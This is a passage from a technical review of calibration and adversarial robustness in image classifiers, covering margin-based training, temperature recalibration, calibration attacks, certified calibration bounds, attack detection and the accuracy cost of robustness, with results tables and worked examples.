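where x̃ is a copy of the image with mild noise and blur. The second term acts only when the true class's margin m is below 1, so it mainly affects wrong or barely correct predictions. At m = 0, it pushes the margin up at a rate of 0.2 per unit, compared with 0.5 from cross-entropy if there are only two classes. At m = −5 its rate is 1.2, more than cross-entropy's 0.99, so a mislabelled image could have a large influence on training.

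The third term rewards predictions that stay the same on the altered copy. In *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection* (2024), Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this might help. They argue that making a network's features more stable under Gaussian noise reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input.

Khazem motivates the objective with the ratio of margin to slope, which guarantees a radius only if the limit on the slope holds throughout the neighbourhood. MaCS doesn't compute such a limit, and stable probabilities under sampled noise don't imply one. Khazem acknowledges this and treats the KL term as an empirical substitute.

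The experiments covered six image datasets and seven architectures, starting from networks pre-trained on ImageNet. MaCS had the highest clean accuracy in 27 of 38 combinations and tied for highest in three more. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, averaged over three runs. The corruption tests altered test images with effects such as noise, blur, weather and compression. Mixup trains on blends of images and their labels.

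| Dataset | Training | Clean | Corrupted images | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 87.6% | 39.9% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss | 87.4% | 40.9% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | 88.9% | 41.9% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | 89.6% | 42.7% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | MaCS | 91.1% | 43.5% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 63.4% | 20.0% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss | 62.9% | 20.9% | 12.9% |
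| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing | 65.4% | 22.3% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup | 66.3% | 23.2% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | MaCS | 69.2% | 24.6% | 3.1% |

MaCS improved both accuracy and calibration, although label smoothing matched its ECE on CIFAR-100 and adjusting the temperature after training lowered the cross-entropy network's ECE to 3.4%. The baseline here also looks weak, since Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 95% on CIFAR-10. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more modern convolutional network, MaCS only lowered ECE on CIFAR-100 from 19.3% to 12.6%. The margin term alone gave 16.5% and the KL term alone gave 14.3%, so both contributed. Training took about twice as long as with cross-entropy.

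The robustness tests used only noise and other corruptions, not adversarial attacks. In Khazem's breakdown of the ResNet-50 results on CIFAR-10 by corruption type, MaCS gained 2.7 points over cross-entropy on noise and 2.3 on blur, the two changes used in its training, but only 0.8 on weather effects and 1.3 on digital ones. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, beat MaCS on all four types, and combining the two methods did better still. These results don't show how far the nearest decision boundary is, because random corruptions seldom push an image in its most vulnerable direction.

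Khazem also measured how much random noise changed the logits of ConvNeXt-Tiny on CIFAR-100. With MaCS, the average margin rose from 2.31 to 3.64 and the sensitivity to noise fell from 4.87 to 3.52. The ratio of margin to sensitivity therefore more than doubled, though it isn't a guaranteed radius. A higher average margin doesn't necessarily mean more overconfidence, because the average also rises when wrong predictions become less confident.

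The paper also lists exactly the same two margins for ResNet-50 as for another architecture, which is unlikely. It reports a gain of 5.0 points for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, but its own results give 3.5.

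## Recalibration after training, and calibration under attack

Better calibration doesn't require a new training loss. In Khazem's CIFAR-100 comparison, adjusting the temperature after ordinary training calibrated a network almost as well as training it with MaCS did. Such methods keep the weights fixed and change only how logits become probabilities. They take little computation and work on networks that can't be retrained.

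### One temperature for all inputs

Temperature scaling, the standard method since 2017, has one parameter:

1. Set aside labelled validation images that the network did not train on, and compute their logits.
2. Find the positive number T that minimises the average of −ln p_y over these images, where p_y is the true class's probability after dividing the logits by T.
3. Divide the logits of every later input by the same T.

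A single temperature above 1 lowers confidence on every input, and one below 1 raises it, so neither can correct a network that is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, found such differences in a vision transformer on ImageNet. Among images with similar confidence, the network tended to be more underconfident on those with a larger margin between the two highest logits. Their method, SMART, therefore uses this margin to choose a temperature for each input.

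### Why the margin narrows the choice

Suppose an input should have confidence p. The temperature must then satisfy

Σₖ exp(−(z_top − zₖ)/T) = (1 − p)/p

where the sum covers every class except the top one. The smallest of the gaps z_top − zₖ is the margin m, and the other gaps are at least as large. With K classes, the sum therefore lies between exp(−m/T) and (K − 1) · exp(−m/T). For p above ½, solving for T gives

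m / ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)) ≤ T ≤ m / ln(p/(1 − p))

For three classes with logits (5, 3, 1) and a target confidence of 0.8, the margin is 2, so T must lie between 2/ln 8 = 0.96 and 2/ln 4 = 1.44. The exact value is 1.27, which lowers the confidence from 0.87 to 0.80. T would equal the lower limit if the third logit were also 3, and would approach the upper limit as the third logit decreased.

The top logit alone gives no such limits. If it is 5, the other two logits could both be 4.9, which requires a temperature of 0.05, or both be −15, which requires a temperature of 9.6.

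The permitted interval widens as the margin m grows, contrary to what Guo and colleagues say, because their formula makes both limits proportional to m. Doubling the margin from 2 to 4 doubles the interval's width, but the ratio of the limits stays the same. At a target of 0.8, this ratio is 1.5 for three classes and about 6 for ImageNet's thousand. For targets of ½ or less, there is no upper limit. The margin is clearly more informative than the top logit, but with many classes it still leaves a wide range of permitted values.

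The inequality also takes the target confidence as given. How often predictions with a certain margin are correct depends on the network and the data, so SMART has to learn it from validation images.

### Fitting SMART

A small network with 16 hidden units and 49 parameters takes the margin as its only input and returns a temperature above 0.1. Guo and colleagues fit it by minimising a smoothed version of ECE. Ordinary ECE jumps when a prediction crosses from one confidence group to the next, which makes it awkward to optimise. SMART counts each prediction partly towards several of 15 groups, with less weight the further its confidence is from a group's centre. It also replaces each absolute gap between confidence and accuracy with √(gap² + 0.001²) − 0.001, which rounds off the corner at zero.

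They chose this loss because the usual one, −ln p_y, can make calibration worse. When they fitted SMART to an ImageNet transformer by minimising the usual loss, it fell throughout 80 passes through the data, but ECE began to rise after pass 30. By the end, the loss was 15% lower than at pass 30, and ECE was 8% higher in relative terms.

The table gives ECE before and after recalibration, averaged over five runs. In parameterised temperature scaling (PTS), a neural network predicts each input's temperature from its logits. The spline method fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy.

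| Dataset and network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | PTS | Spline | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.34% | 1.38% | 1.10% | 1.52% | 0.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.53% | 5.61% | 1.96% | 3.48% | 1.37% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.65% | 2.17% | 0.95% | 0.62% | 0.52% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 5.62% | 3.60% | 1.23% | 0.91% | 0.48% |
| Corrupted ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 8.28% | 5.24% | 1.27% | 1.71% | 1.06% |
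| ImageNet sketches, ResNet-50 | 22.32% | 2.06% | 1.69% | 9.76% | 0.92% |

SMART had the lowest ECE in 24 of 26 combinations of dataset and network, tied for lowest in one, and came a close second in the other. Some of its leads were small. For example, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, a method with one temperature per class reached an ECE of 0.83%, and the gap between the two methods was smaller than that method's variation between runs. Fitting and applying SMART to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took 23 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for temperature scaling and 1,050 seconds for PTS.

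Much of SMART's advantage comes from the loss. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, SMART had an ECE of 3.62% when fitted with −ln p_y as the loss, hardly better than ordinary temperature scaling at 3.73%. With the smoothed ECE as the loss, SMART reached 0.48%, PTS 0.77% and a single temperature 3.08%. A low ECE therefore required both a flexible temperature and a suitable loss, and using the margin instead of all the logits lowered it by another 0.3 points. Replacing the margin with the top logit as SMART's input raised ECE from 0.48% to 0.91%.

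These results also favour SMART because it minimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. A method could reach an ECE of zero by giving every image a confidence equal to the network's overall accuracy, but those confidences would not show which predictions are more likely to be wrong. Guo and colleagues accept that SMART aims at reliability and may not score best on every measure of probability quality. They also expect the margin to be too coarse where many classes compete at once. SMART gives the logits (5, 3, 1) and (5, 3, 3) the same temperature, although the second prediction is less certain.

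### What a temperature can't change

Dividing logits by a positive temperature preserves their order, even when the temperature varies between inputs, because all the logits for one input are divided by the same temperature. A network recalibrated this way therefore predicts the same class as the original for every input, attacked or not, so its decision boundaries and true robust accuracy are unchanged.

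Measured accuracy under attack can still rise, as it did for Raina and colleagues' film-review classifier, so anyone testing a recalibrated network should also attack the original logits.

Guo and colleagues nevertheless report that, across CIFAR-10 images, the margin had a correlation of 0.68 with the length of the shortest successful change that the Carlini–Wagner attack found. A linear fit on the margin therefore accounts for about 46% of the variation in these lengths. Differences in slope between images probably explain much of the rest, since the distance to the boundary is roughly the margin divided by the slope. The correlation makes the margin a reasonable sign of which images lie near a boundary.

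### Calibrated probabilities and unstable decisions

Calibration describes averages over many predictions, so a calibrated model can still make arbitrary decisions about individuals. Suppose two independent yes-or-no facts about loan applicants are each true half the time, and the risk of default is 90% when both are true, 50% when one is and 10% when neither is. A model given only one of these facts should output a risk of 70% when that fact is true and 30% when it is false. Two such models, each given a different fact, are both perfectly calibrated and right 70% of the time, yet they disagree about half of all applicants.

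Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, measured this kind of disagreement on nine credit-risk datasets. Cavus used software to train up to 20 models of several types on each dataset, and kept those whose ability to rank applicants by risk was within 5% of the best model's. An applicant's instability is the share of these models that disagree with the best one. This share reached 50% to 80% for applicants whose predicted risk was near the 50% threshold.

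Cavus then recalibrated every model with three methods other than temperature scaling. One of them, Platt scaling, fits an offset as well as a slope, so unlike a single temperature, it can move an applicant's predicted probability across the 50% threshold. Recalibration reduced disagreement in five of the larger datasets. Overall, average disagreement for the less common outcome fell from 13.8% to between 8.4% and 9.8%, depending on the method.

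On the two datasets with 1,000 and 1,319 applicants, where the models were already well calibrated, recalibration increased both ECE and disagreement. Cavus calls this the over-calibration paradox and attributes it to overfitting, since recalibration was fitted on only 200 to 264 applicants. The explanation is plausible, but the test sets were just as small. In a group of 20 predictions that are each right with probability 0.75, chance alone produces an average gap of about 8 points between confidence and accuracy. Two small datasets can't establish the "fundamental structural vulnerability" that Cavus claims.

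The instability in this study comes from choosing between models, not from changing the input. The study supports the general point that good calibration doesn't make individual decisions stable, but it doesn't measure distances to a decision boundary.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also change the confidence without changing the class. In the earlier two-input example, with logit difference 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the boundary lies 0.4 from the point (1, 1), where the confidence is 0.88. A change of length 0.3 cannot alter the class, but it can move the logit difference from 2 to anywhere between 0.5 and 3.5, and so the confidence to anywhere between 0.62 and 0.97. If every prediction with confidence below 0.8 were referred to a human expert, an attacker could use such changes to trigger or prevent referrals, and monitoring accuracy alone would not detect this.

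Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four such attacks. They lower confidence, raise it, make it random, or combine the first two to do the most damage. The last of these lowers confidence on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones. If a network with K classes has accuracy q, correct predictions can fall to a confidence of almost 1/K and wrong ones can rise to 1, so ECE can reach

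q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K

For ten classes and 90% accuracy, the limit is 91%. Obadinma and colleagues measured ECE and a second calibration error that doesn't use groups, testing convolutional networks and vision transformers on three image datasets, including one of traffic signs. The attacks kept every predicted label and used either the network's gradients or only its outputs. They seriously distorted confidence, and the defences and recalibration methods the researchers tried, including two of their own, still had significant limitations.

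In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) give figures for similar attacks, using a version of ECE that puts the same number of predictions in each group. The attack in the third column lowers the true class's probability, and the attack in the fourth lowers the predicted class's probability. Neither changes the predicted class.

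| Network and budget | No attack | Lower true class | Lower predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 8/255 | 3.06% | 18.79% | 11.87% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, 8/255 | 20.69% | 23.51% | 25.59% |
| ImageNet, ordinary, 2/255 | 3.70% | 47.23% | 25.17% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained, 2/255 | 9.03% | 11.62% | 13.54% |

Adversarial training limited the damage, but both adversarially trained networks were poorly calibrated even before the attacks. They seem to have been underconfident, because an attack that raised confidence in the predicted class reduced calibration error, to 11.92% on CIFAR-10 and 0.91% on ImageNet.

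### Certifying calibration

Emde and colleagues then ask how bad calibration could become under any attack within a budget R. They start from randomised smoothing, which gives two guarantees for an input, each with high probability: the predicted class stays the same within R, and the confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

The worst Brier score follows directly from the confidence bounds. The version used here considers only the predicted class and averages (c − z)², where z is the confidence and c is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The attacker can't change the predicted class, so c is fixed, and each term is largest when a correct prediction has its lowest possible confidence, l, or a wrong one has its highest, u. For example, if one correct prediction's confidence can range from 0.6 to 0.8 and one wrong prediction's from 0.5 to 0.7, the worst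 score is (0.4² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.325.

ECE is harder because it averages within groups before taking absolute values. Suppose one group covers confidences from 0.5 up to 0.75 and another covers the rest. The confidences 0.6 and 0.7 that gave the worst Brier score both fall in the lower group. Its average confidence is 0.65 and its accuracy is 0.5, so ECE is only 0.15. Raising the correct prediction's confidence to 0.75 moves it to the upper group. The gaps of 0.25 and 0.7 are now in separate groups and no longer cancel, so ECE rises to 0.475. An attacker may therefore increase ECE by making a correct prediction more confident.

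Emde and colleagues turn this into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables are whole numbers. For N predictions and M groups, aₙₘ is 1 if prediction n belongs to group m and 0 otherwise, and zₙₘ is its confidence if it belongs there. The program maximises

(1/N) · Σₘ |Σₙ aₙₘ(cₙ − zₙₘ)|

under three conditions. Each prediction belongs to exactly one group, its confidence respects both the certified limits and the group's own limits, and it can't join a group that its certified limits don't reach. A numerical solver runs in minutes and found calibration errors up to about 0.2 higher than gradient ascent on a smoothed ECE did.

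The solver may still miss the maximum, so the reported figure can be lower than the worst case the limits allow. Emde and colleagues therefore call it an approximate certificate. The Brier bound does not understate the worst case in this way.

They also trained networks against these attacks. At each step, they searched for input changes that maximise either the Brier score or the approximate worst-case ECE, then updated the weights to reduce cross-entropy on the altered inputs. They ran ten passes of this training after ordinary adversarial training for smoothed networks. The CIFAR-10 results below compare networks within 3 points of the highest certified accuracy at each ℓ2 budget.

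| ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, adversarial training | Worst-case ECE, Brier attacks | Worst-case ECE, ECE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.90% | 9.97% | 10.06% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.83% | 27.07% | 27.22% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.30% | 41.32% | 42.16% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.36% | 52.13% | 47.08% |

The gains are negligible at small budgets and reach 9.3 points at the largest. At a budget of 1, the worst-case Brier score fell from 0.36 to 0.25. On ImageNet the effect was only 1–2%. Emde and colleagues tried 16 settings for each starting network and reported the best, which makes the new methods look somewhat better than they are. However, they found that further adversarial training couldn't achieve the same calibration.

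Even the best network could have an ECE of 47% at a budget of 1, which makes its confidence nearly useless against a capable attacker. The calculation also leaves out images whose predicted class has no certificate at that budget, where an attacker may be able to change the class as well as the confidence.

### A faster estimate from the slope

Smoothing took 100,000 noisy copies of each image in these experiments. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, need only the gradient of the confidence at each image, and their method works on any differentiable classifier without retraining. For each confidence group k, they bound the calibration error under changes of Euclidean length up to R by

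calibration error on clean data + √(ln(2/α)/(2mₖ)) + Lₖ · R

Here mₖ is the number of images in the group, α = 0.05, and Lₖ is the largest gradient norm of the confidence among those images. The bound covers only images whose confidence is far enough from the group's edges to stay inside the group. With a clean error of 0.03, 100 images, Lₖ = 0.5 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.03 + 0.136 + 0.05, or about 0.22.

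Fillioux and colleagues call this a certificate, but two of its terms don't justify the name. One is the gradient norm, which measures the slope only at the image. In the two-input example, the confidence has a gradient of length 0.525 at (1, 1), so for R = 0.1 the formula allows a fall of 0.052, while the true fall can be 0.063. For R = 0.3, the formula allows 0.157, while the true fall can be 0.258.

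The second term is a standard allowance for sampling error, the difference between accuracy on a finite sample and accuracy in general. It can be too small for an attack, which can flip many predicted labels at once. If all 100 images in a group lie within R of a boundary, an attack could reduce their accuracy from 0.90 to 0, far more than the 0.136 allowed. Emde and colleagues avoid this problem by first requiring a guarantee on the predicted class.

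CalCErt is therefore better judged as an estimate. For vision transformers of three sizes and R = 0.1, calibration error under noise and four attacks stayed below the bound in 90–99% of groups on eight of eleven medical image tasks. Two simpler estimates, based on calibration error measured on altered images, held in fewer than half of groups. However, CalCErt's bounds were loose, differing from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average for the two smaller transformers. On the other three tasks, whose training and test images come from somewhat different sources, the bound held less often, and in only 23–57% of groups with a ResNet-18.

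A network with a proven Lipschitz constant L could supply what CalCErt lacks. An input change of size at most R can change any logit difference by at most √2 · L · R, so the predicted class stays the same if the margin is larger than this. The bound also limits how much the confidence can change. For the logits (5, 3, 1), L = 1 and R = 36/255, the confidence must stay between 0.84 and 0.89.

### Rejecting inputs with small margins

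The same inequality can help detect attacks. Suppose an attacker moves an image by at most ε and the class changes from i to j. Class j did not lead class i at the original image, so its lead at the altered image can't exceed √2 · L · ε. A system that refuses every input with a margin up to that value will therefore refuse every successful attack of size up to ε, whatever algorithm produced it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build detectors on this argument in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. The same threshold certifies a prediction at radius ε, so the system also refuses every clean input that lacks such a certificate.

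For ordinary networks, where no useful L is known, Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value by altering the received input slightly and measuring how much the margin changes. One of their two detectors also uses a reference value for the margin to keep the estimate from being too low. In tests on VGG16, an older convolutional network, using CIFAR-10, the detectors rejected every successful attack within the tested budget. Between 62% and 82% of those attacks also met the condition for a formal guarantee. For the others, the estimates of L were too small for a proof, so the detectors are not guaranteed to catch similar inputs.

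How useful the method is depends heavily on the budget. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16 and ε = 0.1, it caught all the attacks and refused 3.6% of clean images, whereas an earlier detector caught 89.5% and refused 11.2%. On the CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.5, one detector refused 93.6% of clean images, which would make the classifier nearly unusable. Adversarial training reduced the refusal rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

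### Does a second look add anything to confidence?

Another way to find doubtful predictions is to alter the input harmlessly and see whether the answer changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild alterations to each image: rotation, noise, blur, JPEG compression, and changes in brightness and contrast. Their consistency score averages two numbers, the share of alterations that leave the predicted class unchanged and 1 minus the average change in confidence.

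They compared this score with ordinary softmax confidence by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless score. Over 201 evaluations on unaltered images, consistency was worse than confidence in every family of models. For pre-trained convolutional networks with fixed weights, its AUROC was lower by 0.057 on average, although it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

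Consistency adds little to confidence as a way to identify errors, because both depend on the margin. An alteration that moves the logits by a vector Δ can change the class only if the margin is at most √2 times the length of Δ. Since confidence already reflects the margin closely, consistency can add information only if the logits move further for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same margin. They barely do. Among images with similar margins, the length of Δ identified errors with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

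Kalita and Singh also say that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of predictions by confidence. This is true for two classes but not always for three. At T = 1, the logits (10, 8, 0) give a confidence of 0.88 and (10, 7.5, 7.5) give 0.86. At T = 0.5, the confidences are 0.982 and 0.987, so the order reverses. Recalibration can therefore change which predictions a system refers to a human without changing the predictions themselves.

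The same inequality also gives a guarantee against the mild alterations that takes little computation. For each image in an unlabelled set, one records √2 times the length of the longest Δ that any of the six alterations causes. With 999 images and an accepted risk of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these values. If a new image comes from the same source as the others, the chance that its margin is above the threshold and its class still changes under one of the alterations is at most 5%. In 84 runs, the observed failure rate never exceeded the chosen risk. The guarantee covers six random alterations, not the worst change of a given size. A stable prediction can also be wrong, as many were on a dataset of retinal scans. Differences in class frequencies between the training and test sets accounted for about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy.

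Consistency did add information when the confidence itself was misleading. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, it identified errors better than the margin did, though the gain didn't carry over to types of corruption not seen in training. Under PGD attacks with a budget of 2/255, it distinguished clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence.

A value below 0.5 means that the attacked images usually had the higher confidence. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' argument, because √2 · L · ε is large when L is large. In an ordinary network the logits change so fast that an attack can cross the boundary and build up a large margin on the other side with only a small change to the image. However, a little blur or noise can often undo the attack. An attacker who knows about the check can search for changes that survive the blur or noise. Kalita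 and Singh found that such attacks evade the check but succeed much less often in changing the class.

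## What the methods share, where they differ and what they cost in accuracy

Most of the methods described so far are designed to raise the ratio of margin to slope. They differ in whether they act only at the training images or at all inputs, and therefore in the guarantees they provide.

### The methods side by side

The table uses one main experiment for each method. Hoffman and colleagues tested the Jacobian penalty, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues the loss-gradient penalty, and Farnia and colleagues spectral normalisation. The LipNeXt figures come from Hu and colleagues, the temperature figures from Béthune and colleagues, and the bounded transformer figures from Newhouse and colleagues. Signed numbers are changes in percentage points.

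| Method and data | Quantity controlled | Norm | Where | Guarantee | Training cost | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty, CIFAR-10 | Slope of all logits | Frobenius | Training images | None | 1.3 to 2 times ordinary | −1.4 | Attack distance about doubled |
| Loss-gradient penalty, ImageNet | Slope of the loss | ℓ1 | Training images | None | 2.5 times ordinary | −6.4 | From 0% to 51.6%, AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
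| Spectral normalisation, CIFAR-10 | Largest singular value of each layer | Spectral | Everywhere | No useful certificate | 1.05 times adversarial training | 0 in ordinary training | +12 under PGD, when added to adversarial training |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | Slope of the whole network | ℓ2 | Everywhere | Certificate, in exact arithmetic | No ordinary baseline | 57.0%, no ordinary baseline | 41.2% certified, ℓ2 36/255 |
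| Temperature raised from 1/8 to 2 in a 1-Lipschitz network, CIFAR-10 | Size of the margins | ℓ2 | Training images, with the slope bounded everywhere | Certificate | Unchanged | −17.8 | +28.4 certified, ℓ2 108/255 |
| Bounded transformer, text | Singular values of the weights | RMS | Everywhere | Bound too large to use | 4 times the training text | +0.1 | Not tested |
| CalMO, CIFAR-10 | Margin and its slope | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | Training images and attacked copies | None | Three added attack steps | +0.2 to +4.9 | Not tested |
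| MaCS, CIFAR-10 | Margin and stability under noise | – | Training images and noisy copies | None | 2 times ordinary | +3.5 | Not tested under attack |
| SMART | Confidence | – | Each input, after training | None | No retraining | 0 | 0 |

Controlling the slope everywhere makes a certificate possible, but the certificate is useful only if the proved bound is small. Spectral normalisation and the bounded transformer both constrain the weights, which act on every input, yet neither gave a useful certificate in these experiments. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being able to prove it are separate properties. The distance from an input to a linear classifier's boundary is easy to calculate exactly, but it may be tiny. A network may also withstand every known attack without there being any way to prove that it is stable.

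The loss-gradient penalty and the higher temperature reduced clean accuracy the most, but they also greatly improved robustness. CalMO and MaCS raised clean accuracy, but their baselines were weak and neither was tested under adversarial attack, so they aren't evidence that robustness can improve without a loss of clean accuracy.

### Why most of these figures can't be ranked

An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets every pixel value change by up to ε, so the Euclidean change to an image with n pixel values can be as large as ε√n. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of 150,528 is about 388. A budget of 4/255 therefore allows a Euclidean change of up to 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1. LipNeXt's ImageNet certificates cover Euclidean changes of up to 36/255 or 1. The table compares these three budgets, with changes to pixel values given in brightness levels out of 255.

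| Budget | Longest Euclidean change | Largest change to one value | Change per value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 6.1 | 4 levels | 4 levels |
| ℓ2 1 | 1 | 255 levels | 0.66 levels |
| ℓ2 36/255 | 0.14 | 36 levels | 0.09 levels |

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can change a single value from 0 to 255, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. But a certificate at that ℓ2 budget is guaranteed to cover changes to all the values at once only if each is at most about two thirds of a level. Conversely, a network that withstands every ℓ∞ change of 4/255 is certain to withstand ℓ2 changes only up to 4/255, one ninth of 36/255. These conversions assume the worst case, and a real network may do better. Still, they show why we can't tell which network is more robust by comparing the 51.6% for the loss-gradient penalty with the 41.2% for LipNeXt. The first figure is also an upper estimate,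 while the second is a lower bound.

The same ℓ2 budget is also much more demanding on small images. A budget of 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.65 levels, seven times as much as on a 224 × 224 image.

Certificates with the same norm, budget and dataset can still differ in what they guarantee and how much computation they need. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) compares certificates on ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14. Randomised smoothing certified 56.1% of images as correct and stable, using 2,000 passes through the network per image. LiResNet, the Lipschitz-bounded network from 2023, certified 35.0% with one pass. LipNeXt has since reached 41.2% at almost the same budget, so smoothing still certifies more images, but it needs more computation and each certificate has a small chance of being false.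 The networks have different architectures, which may explain part of the gap.

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a guarantee that needs less computation. They use unlabelled images to calibrate a test so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass it when an attack has changed their predictions. The test certified 56.1% of predictions as stable, correct or not, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing, and took 51 passes through the classifier instead of 2,000. However, the 5% limit is an average over all inputs, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular image or class, and false approvals could be concentrated in one class.

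### The strongest results in late 2026

These appear to be among the strongest published results for networks without random components. The Swin-L figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), and the MeanSparse figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust.

| Test | Network | Clean | Robust | Measure |
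|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% | AutoAttack |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L, adversarially trained | 79.7% | 62.3% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | Certificate |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | Certificate |

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 without adversarial training, which would be the highest at that perturbation size. But its network is randomised, so the test used a different version of AutoAttack, which averages over 20 random draws. The result isn't directly comparable with the 75.3% above, and no independent group seems to have checked it.

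Some researchers have combined methods from different families. For example, adding spectral normalisation or a Jacobian penalty to adversarial training improved robustness. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) combines larger margins with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. It reports slightly higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than AOL and SLL, which used much larger networks. Nobody seems to have compared gradient penalties, spectral constraints and margin-aware training on the same network under the same attacks.

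### How much clean accuracy robust networks lose

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. The last two columns give the average drop in clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Test | Networks | Average under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy lost | Lost, exact architecture matches only |
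|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 |

Only two robust networks had higher clean accuracy than their matched baselines, both by about 0.4 points.

The baselines come from other projects with their own training recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. About half have an architecture that is related to the robust network's but not identical. Bunzel used an older training recipe for some of the ImageNet baselines, and a newer one would probably increase the measured accuracy loss. The robust networks date from 2018 to 2024, so the averages include many that later methods have surpassed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, since their ordinary and adversarially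 trained Swin-B networks started from the same pre-trained weights. In that comparison, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.0 points, close to Bunzel's ImageNet average.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

A loss of accuracy in existing networks doesn't show that every robust classifier must lose accuracy. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which the loss is unavoidable. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1. Its first feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

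With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by −0.06y. This changes the mean to −0.03y, and the sign of the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

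A more sophisticated classifier can't avoid the problem. After the attack, the weak features of an input from class +1 have exactly the distribution that class −1 normally has. Suppose the weak features come from that distribution. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the first feature is +1, and b the probability that it does so when the first feature is −1. Then

robust accuracy on class +1 ≤ 0.95a + 0.05b

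clean error on class −1 = 0.05a + 0.95b

Nineteen times the clean error is 0.95a + 18.05b, which is at least as large as the robust accuracy. The same argument works with the classes exchanged. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a clean error of 1%, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

This proof covers every classifier and any amount of training data, so better training can't help. But it requires a budget large enough to make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. Experiments, rather than this example, would have to show whether a budget of 8/255 does this to photographs.

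The 2019 paper that introduced TRADES divides the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly but that lie within the budget of a decision boundary. For the Swin-B networks at ℓ∞ 4/255, AutoAttack gives these estimates:

| Training | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
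| Ordinary | 15.8% | 84.2% | 100% |
| Gradient penalty | 22.2% | 26.2% | 48.4% |
| Adversarial | 22.8% | 21.1% | 43.9% |

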